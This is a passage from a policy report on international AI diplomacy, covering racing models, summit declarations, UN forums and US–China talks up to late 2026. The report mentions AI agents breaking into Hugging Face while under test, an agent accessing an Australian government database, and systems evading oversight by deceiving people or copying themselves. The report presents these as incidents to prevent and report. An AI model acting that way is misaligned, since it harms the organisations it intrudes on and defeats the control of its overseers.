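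A rival's loss of control over its AI would be worse than its success, but some officials may not believe this. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" for the view that defeat is worse than a gamble on everyone's survival. An official who thinks this way doesn't want the rival to lose control, but won't give up much to prevent it.

**Sharing safety research could encourage racing.** If shared research halved all three risks in the worked example, the thresholds would double, from 267 to 533 and from 800 to 1,600. Two states that both put L at 500 could previously have settled on joint restraint, with a 5% risk. With the shared research, both would race, and the risk would be 12.5%. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that faster safety research favours restraint, because in their model it also lets careful developers move faster. The effect of sharing therefore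 depends partly on what states share. A test that takes a week instead of three months helps a careful developer keep up, whereas a better way to stop an AI system in an emergency may tempt a reckless developer to race.

The claim is strong enough to justify warning a rival about a system that is spreading across borders, since the government giving the warning gives up little and the rival may be the next victim. It does not show that a government will slow its own developers for a rival's sake.

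### What stands in the way

Negotiators can do more about secrecy than about any other obstacle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies don't need to know everything about each other, as long as they find out about a rival's attempt to take the lead soon enough to respond. A useful agreement could therefore cover a few facts, such as the start of a very large training run, and leave the AI model's design secret. Whether anyone could check those facts depends on the verification methods available.

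A joint pause is harder to reach when one state is far ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good, and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas show that two equal states can settle on a joint pause. Under the same assumptions, if one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the other races, which the paper calls "subversion". The weaker state races because it has little to lose and racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%.

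By the same formulas, the laggard would also pause if the loser could count on 40% of the prize. Tan also recommends sharing the prize, along with making developers liable for the harm they cause. Between states, sharing looks more practical than liability, because no international court could make a great power pay for a catastrophe. States might guarantee each other access to medical discoveries or AI services. But the laggard would have to trust the leader to keep that promise after winning, which is a lot to ask.

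The leader also has reason to object, because in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, a company that is ahead holds back while its competitor catches up. A politician would find that difficult to defend in public. Negotiators could look for measures that don't change who is ahead, such as safety tests that both sides run before releasing a model.

Domestic politics, including corporate lobbying, can defeat a deal that serves both countries. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which rewards quick results. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public evidence that China is trying to win such a race, though this does not rule out secret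 efforts.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several other American AI companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies. A negotiator can't settle that dispute, but can start with steps that ministers may take under existing law.

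#### The fear that talks are a trap

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the case against negotiating. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones ignore it. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They also recall Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. And they think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and an email scam at noon. (This last argument comes from a section that they say an AI model largely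 wrote.)

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's objections can be answered. They argue against agreements that limit or transfer technology, and a duty to report a runaway agent does neither. They also want to deny China chips and manufacturing tools, which requires knowing where that equipment goes. If governments can track it well enough to deny it, they can use some of the same information to check compliance with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg reply, in effect, that China gets around the controls, citing smuggled chips and Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, but this weakens their own policy too.

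The worry about unequal enforcement has no complete answer, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a one-party state is applying a rule to its own laboratories. Until there are ways of checking, the sensible response is to avoid any promise that would do serious damage if the other side secretly broke it. A Chinese official could likewise suspect that a freeze on development is an attempt to keep China in second place for good.

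### Deterrence, a lead or resilience instead

Some strategists would rather rely on threats. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dan Hendrycks and others have outlined how the United States and China might keep each other in check by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. This would not need a treaty, and a state that doubted its rival's promises could still believe that the rival was able to strike. For this to work, each side would have to detect a dangerous project in time, disable it, and avoid starting a larger war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's seemingly harmless computing. Deterrence would also need some diplomacy, because a government can't avoid crossing a red line it doesn't know about.

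Others would rely on a secure lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety when the time came. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a lead of two weeks. This approach also doesn't require the United States to trust Beijing.

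However, the leading country has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg say that the United States should go as quickly as possible, and a country that follows their advice will never slow down. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and would then accept American terms. They also mention the view that spies could soon erase any advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Even a large lead does not protect a country from losing control of its own system.

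*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a different proposal from RAND, calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. This involves neither winning the AI race nor slowing it, and a government can do it without other states' agreement. It would help against some incidents even if every negotiation failed, but it would help less against a system that nobody could contain.

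Governments can combine these policies with talks. The policies affect what a government will accept because they determine how well it could manage without an agreement.

### Mapping interests before the talks

A party's walk-away point is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. A small team can estimate this point for its own side and for each counterpart using the following steps.

1. **Find out who decides.** List the ministries, armed services, legislators and companies that could approve a deal or block it.
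2. **Write down what each wants and fears.** Keep apart its fears about its own AI, about the rival's AI and about the talks themselves. Note the evidence for each entry, and mark guesses as guesses.
3. **Describe the next two years without a deal.** A party that expects to do well on its own will walk away early.
4. **Ask how it would respond to restraint, and how to racing.** If it would race in both cases, proposals for limits are premature, and the team should work on shared evidence and incident reports. If it would match the other side, reassurance and verification deserve the effort. If it would restrain itself anyway, ask it to say so publicly.
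5. **List possible concessions.** Look for things that cost the giver little and matter to the receiver. Strike out any that would mainly make it safer to race.
6. **Let someone attack the result.** A colleague who knows the other country well should argue its side and look for places where the team has assumed that the rival thinks as it does.

For talks between a state that leads in AI and one that is catching up, the first draft might look like this. The entries are invented.

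| | Leading state | State catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | To keep its lead and hear early about foreign agents in its networks | Access to technology and early word of agents in its networks |
| Fears from the talks | Losing secrets, or slowing down alone | A permanent second place |
| Walks away from | Any duty to hand over model designs | Any limit that binds it but not the leader |
| Could offer | Incident reports, safety test methods, a share of the benefits | Incident reports, visits to data centres |

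Both states could offer incident reports and want to receive them, so the talks could begin with those. Visits to data centres would probably have to wait until the leading state was ready to discuss sharing the benefits.

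## Choosing the forum

A government that wants to learn early about AI agents that have escaped human control has to choose a forum in which to ask for that information, and in 2026 it had several options. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed sharing information about AI incidents at Évian in France in June, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, already had a system for classifying such incidents. In September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the United States and China had by then discussed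 a notification system of their own.

These forums differ in who attends, how fast they work and what they can oblige states to do. Few suit a conversation in which a government admits that a company on its soil has lost control of an AI system. The table shows how the forums stood in autumn 2026.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Loss of control on the agenda | Confidential matters | Speed | Results |
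|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | States the host invites; over 80 endorsed the 2026 declaration | None | In the 2023 and 2024 texts, not since | Poor | A meeting every 6 to 12 months so far | Declarations, company commitments, the Safety Report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | None | Indirectly, under safety and human oversight | Poor | Yearly; one more session mandated | A summary by the co-chairs |
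| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Can bind all UN members | Yes, in September 2026 | Good in closed meetings | Days, unless a member blocks action | Briefings and debates |
| G7 and OECD | 7 states and the EU; 38 states | None | In part, through the G7's code for developers | Fair | Months | Code of conduct, company reports, incident categories |
| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that join | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Not by name | Poor | Years | A treaty, open for signature since 2024 |
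| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none Western | A founding agreement | No specific commitments | Untested | Untested | The founding agreement |
| US-China talks | Two | None so far | Yes, through incidents | Good | Days, if the leaders want it | A narrow deal on AI incidents |

On paper, the Security Council is the strongest of these forums. But the United States and China, which host most of the world's largest AI computing systems, can each veto its resolutions, so the Council can't bind the states it would most need to bind.

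### How loss of control dropped out of the summits

Britain started the summit series to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the prime minister announced the meeting, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm. The wording is vague, but both the United States and China signed it.

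The Seoul summit of May 2024 was more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that severe risks could come from AI systems that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to propose, before the next summit, thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe. China, one of the two countries whose signatures mattered most, took part but did not sign.

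The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the statement is mainly about access to AI, sustainability and work. It commends the earlier summits for their safety work but doesn't mention loss of control. About 60 countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did too little to address national security.

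More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI. It covers safety under the heading of secure and trusted AI, relies on voluntary measures, and doesn't mention loss of control. On the day the declaration was due, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

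The number of countries roughly tripled while loss of control disappeared from the text. The choice of host probably explains this change better than any loss of concern among governments. The host picks the themes and writes the first draft, and both France and India wanted to talk about investment and development. The New Delhi summit also took place five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

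Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. A government that wants loss of control back in the declaration should talk to Swiss officials before they circulate a draft. It will probably have to offer something to the many countries that come for other reasons.

The declarations from the first three AI summits contained only non-binding pledges (PBS, 2025). But the summit series also led to the International AI Safety Report and encouraged several governments to set up AI institutes, and these results have lasted better than the wording of the declarations.

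### What companies did with their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so.

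By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

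These scores measure documents against a more demanding standard than the one the companies agreed to at Seoul, so a company that scored 20% may have fully kept its promise. The missing pause thresholds are more serious, because it is hard to show that a company has gone too far if it never said where it would stop. The assessment also can't show whether companies follow their own frameworks.

The commitments did not name an assessor or set a penalty for missing the deadline. Diplomats who want another round of company promises in Geneva could ask for a named assessor and a date for its first report, neither of which requires a treaty.

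### The first Global Dialogue and three temptations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Scientific Panel. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A week earlier, *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) warned governments against avoiding the subject of security, letting it take over the conversation, and treating developing countries as prizes in the rivalry between great powers. Komaitis did not expect consensus and would consider the Dialogue a success if governments stayed willing to talk.

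By that measure it did reasonably well. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, gave a speech about adoption and growth, although some accounts, including Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), describe the United States as absent.

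The Dialogue's main product is an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who released it on 8 September. States did not negotiate the text, and it commits them to nothing. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI promises a great deal for development, if countries weigh the risks and build real capacity.
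- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Keeping control of advanced AI systems is not among the four, although the subject did come up in Geneva. Human oversight was an official theme, and a United Nations transcript of the second day records a speaker recalling that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. But the meeting did not oblige any state to act on the issue.

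Governments mostly gave in to the first temptation. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Komaitis wrote afterwards that the Dialogue had "naturally self-censored" and that military uses and mass surveillance were among the subjects that received less attention. Aneja and Gupta also found warfare and domestic surveillance largely missing. Lawyers comparing the national statements for EJIL: Talk! found little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. OpenAI's agents began their break-in at Hugging Face four days after the Dialogue closed.

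The second temptation was never much of a danger in Geneva, for the same reason.

The evidence on the third is mixed. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group in the consultations to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Komaitis complains that speakers politely acknowledged developing countries' concerns but kept those concerns apart from the main debate. However, capacity features in half of the co-chairs' list, which suggests otherwise. Universal access to AI is also the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, according to EJIL. The great powers did compete for developing countries that summer, but mainly in Washington and Shanghai.

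Negotiators can use this interest in capacity by offering to train officials to detect foreign AI agents in their networks, which many governments would struggle to do. The training would build those governments' capacity and address the safety concerns of the countries where the agents come from. Such an offer is more likely to succeed in the Dialogue than a speech about superintelligence.

The Global Dialogue's next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. It is the last under the present mandate, whereas the Scientific Panel has three years. The new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The Stack (2026) saw signs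 that UN leaders would push states to start considering a treaty. Given what Kratsios said in New Delhi, a sentence encouraging states to warn each other of loss-of-control incidents looks more attainable.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council first discussed AI risks in 2023, and did so again in 2024 and 2025. Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting about ten weeks after the break-in. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke at the meeting.

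Amodei told the Council that misuse and loss of control were both serious enough for it to address. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He also warned against frightening people with science-fiction imagery, and said the biggest risk was a few companies and countries having far more powerful AI than everyone else.

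The permanent members disagreed about what the Council should do with this advice. France wanted states to make rules together within the UN, and China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks should be held between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia has long argued that the Council's work on AI duplicates efforts elsewhere, the Stimson Center notes.

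On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia has no seat on the Council, though it could have asked to speak there. But a public meeting is a poor place to find out what an agent copied and whether it is still running.

Optimists think the debates matter anyway, because states that keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" gradually turn them into accepted norms. The Center on International Cooperation goes further and thinks the debates contribute to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states consistently act as if bound by them. Speeches alone rarely create such rules, but they could still be useful after an incident, when a victim state could remind another government of what its ambassador had said about human control.

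### Clubs, treaties and China's new organisation

The G7 began its Hiroshima process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The dangers it lists for companies to consider include models that copy themselves or train other models. The OECD runs a reporting framework, updated in May 2026, in which companies describe how they apply the code. A month after the update, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, none of which mentioned the process. The technical work still continues, because it depends on officials rather than on a summit communiqué. The main weakness of the process is that China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

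The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone furthest towards binding law. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. It takes effect once five states have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. However, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so a victim would have to argue that the test could interfere with one of these, and an AI agent's theft of commercial data may not qualify.

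China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help countries develop their own AI. Participants in a Brookings Institution meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Most of them probably see it from a Western point of view, and the organisation is very new. If it starts training officials to handle AI emergencies, other countries will have a practical reason to work with it.

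### Small groups against universal membership

Small groups can reach agreement quickly. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of failed talks in larger forums. By contrast, UN members agreed in September 2024 to hold the Global Dialogue, which first met almost two years later. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

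Agreements written by a small group have less legitimacy. More than 100 countries later joined the 1963 test ban treaty, but France and China, which had not helped write it, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. LeCun's objection to centralised control of AI also applies most strongly to a small group. The UN has the legitimacy of universal membership, but the Center on International Cooperation argues that this same membership makes it hard to agree on more than the least ambitious members will accept.

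The choice of forum depends partly on whom the agreement has to cover. According to Scientific Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between them would cover about 90%. A G7 agreement would miss China's share, and an agreement limited to China's new organisation would miss America's. These figures are useful only for systems that need a great deal of computing power, since a smaller model that someone has copied or published can run almost anywhere.

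Many more countries could be victims, because an escaped agent can enter a network anywhere, as the Australian case shows. A warning shared only between the United States and China would not help Australia. The case for a small group is therefore weakest for warnings and strongest for limits on training and testing, where few states have anything to limit.

The G20 lies between the two. It includes the United States, China, the EU and large developing countries such as India and Brazil, so an agreement there could cover most of the world's computing power and involve a fair range of the countries that a loss of control could harm. Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the parties to a two-state deal, the G20 could claim with some justification to represent more than the countries leading the AI race, though African and small island states would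 still have reason to object.

### Which forum for which task

An open forum is an advantage when countries want shared evidence, so the Scientific Panel that reports to the Global Dialogue is the natural choice. It gives poorer countries that could never produce their own assessment one that they helped commission. An American counterpart may prefer a joint note by scientists from the two sides, because the US government has backed neither the Panel nor the latest Safety Report.

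Bilateral talks suit urgent warnings best, because these warnings need a direct line between a few officials who can speak in confidence. A large forum cannot provide one in the first hours, when the government giving the warning may not know what happened and lawyers for the company involved are advising delay. The two states should also agree on how they will warn other countries, because otherwise each will assume that the other is doing it.

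Technical standards belong with professional standards writers. The OECD can keep incident categories up to date, and the network of AI institutes can compare tests. But both leave out China, wholly or in part, and participants in the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The International Electrotechnical Commission and its sister body ISO have members from both countries. They are slow, and the commission's head, Philippe Metzger, told Stokel-Walker that consensus has become much harder to reach. But the two bodies are still among the few places where American and Chinese engineers routinely agree on a text.

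The most promising route to binding rules is the one from 1963, in which the states with the most to give up write a short treaty and then open it to everyone. They could limit the resentment this causes by showing drafts to other governments through the Global Dialogue before they sign. The Council of Europe convention could add duties on human oversight for its members, but its exemptions make it poorly suited to military systems or unreleased models. The Security Council is better kept for an emergency in which no permanent member has a reason to use its veto, such as an AI system spreading from a state that can't or won't stop it.

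### Forum shopping and a division of labour

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer one wants. The United States opposes UN rules on AI but runs Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on chip and AI supply chains. In June 2026 it also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of AI-led growth. China publicly supports the UN while building an organisation that will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Smaller countries do it too. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June and co-chaired the Global Dialogue in July, a sensible way for a small state to keep its options open.

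The forums that discuss AI overlap. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit, a forum on the information society and the first meeting of a new commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives. The Shanghai conference opened a week later. Military AI has its own series of summits and its own General Assembly resolutions, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The UN also has a permanent body on cybersecurity. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI can't follow all these forums. A break-in by an AI agent could plausibly belong in at least four of them, or in none.

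Incident reporting becomes harder if the G7, the UN and the two great powers each define an incident differently. Nobody can add up the reports, and a government may have to report the same event three times or find that it fits no definition. Participants in the Brookings meeting raised this worry about diverging methods. New York adopted California's definition, which suggests the problem can be solved when both sides want to.

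Some overlap between forums is useful because when one body is stuck, another can carry on. The OECD, for example, kept working on its reporting framework even though the G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their texts. If a single forum handled everything, opponents of AI diplomacy would have one place to block it.

Under a modest division of labour, one forum would handle each task and the others would refer to its result instead of writing their own. The OECD could maintain the incident categories, with a published table showing how they correspond to China's. The United States and China could settle how they warn each other. The Global Dialogue could invite other countries to join and help them detect intrusions, and the Security Council would hear only cases that threatened peace. One participant in the Brookings meeting compared the UN's best role to that of an orchestra's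 conductor, but the United States is unlikely to accept UN direction, so the coordination would have to be informal.

This would be fairly easy to try in 2027. Switzerland is responsible for the summit, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea for the Dialogue, and Britain for the G20. Officials from these four countries could exchange draft agendas early in the year and decide which meeting will deal with incident reporting.

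## Running official talks: the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China lead the world in AI and distrust each other, which makes their talks the best available case of official diplomacy on AI risk. Between November 2023 and November 2026, their presidents discussed AI at five or more summits, and their officials met in Geneva for talks solely about AI.

| Meeting | Who took part | Outcome on AI | Written record |
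|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | A decision to start official talks | Each government's own account |
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese Foreign Ministry officials | Nothing significant | Each government's own account |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | One sentence |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A new dialogue between governments | A Chinese announcement, with no American equivalent |
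| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | Two texts that use different terms |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, with senior ministers | Humans should take part in military decisions | None for this understanding |

### Why Geneva stalled

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed a hotline for AI emergencies. The leaders approved talks between officials, to begin in Switzerland the following year.

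A large American delegation, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. Beijing sees these rules as an attempt to hold China back.

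The officials who have spoken on the record about the Geneva talks are American, so this account may be one-sided. A Chinese diplomat might say that it is hard to discuss the risks of a technology with a government that is cutting off China's supply of it.

The Americans disagree about what the Chinese side believed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing found loss of control abstract because Chinese companies were putting AI into factories and services instead of racing towards AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and have complained about their own shortage of computing power. If Remler is right, calling the risk "theoretical" was partly a bargaining position. Sullivan adds that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any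 American proposal to limit a capability.

A different explanation is that the countries sent the wrong people. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, also from July 2026, describes generalists on both sides. Both accounts could be partly right if policy officials led an American team that included specialists. The sources also disagree about the subject of the meeting, which MacCarthy and Schonander give as military uses of AI.

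Better-matched delegations would probably have had a more useful conversation about runaway AI, but export controls would still have come up, because diplomats raise grievances like that when their governments tell them to. With the American election only months away, China also had little reason to make concessions to a government that might soon be gone.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, views the Geneva talks more favorably. He concedes that they produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He was responsible for the policy, so he has some interest in seeing it this way.

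### One sentence in Lima

In November 2024, in the last weeks of his presidency, Biden met Xi in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite. The Americans wanted to show that the two countries could manage at least one AI risk together. China was wary of American proposals in general. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would have to differ publicly from Russia if it agreed.

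MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima understanding was not a bargain, because each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons. The diplomats negotiated only when and where their leaders would say so. That makes the understanding a smaller achievement but a fairly durable one, since neither side has an obvious reason to break it.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still analyse radar data and give a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

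Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found them not particularly interested. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it both lapsed.

### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead it let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their own systems. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

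The announcement alarmed both governments. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, it prompted quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. This was a sharp reversal, since that same week Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said most of them saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

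Mythos probably succeeded where the American delegation in Geneva had failed because the danger was clear without any theory. A model that can find a way into banks and hospitals threatens every country that has them. China also had its own reason to worry, since American companies could use Mythos to repair their systems and Chinese companies could not. Remler says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

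However, the fear in May was mostly that hackers and terrorists would use such a model, and talks about misuse don't automatically lead to talks about systems that act on their own.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to China in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017 (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Before the trip, a senior American official said that the United States wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

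The two governments then described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which sounds broader and more permanent. In July, the Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had still not issued a parallel statement.

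Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who manages China's trade negotiations with the United States, prepared the next summit. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before it, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on creating an incident channel. During his visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's account of the meeting, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

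This time both governments published a text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage. The Chinese passage is the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
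| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The main difference is in the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Foreign Ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt the term itself.

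This might cause trouble later, because specialists use "superintelligence" to mean a kind of AI that does not exist yet. A lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting an escaped agent could argue that the escape was not an "SI incident" because the agent wasn't superintelligent. One line stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this, and each president could keep using his own term.

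Neither text defines an incident or mentions loss of control. But Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent saying that future discussions could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. In May he had mentioned only the non-state actors. He probably added uncontrollable agents, a subject Chinese officials in Geneva had called theoretical, because OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face.

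### A spoken understanding in Shenzhen

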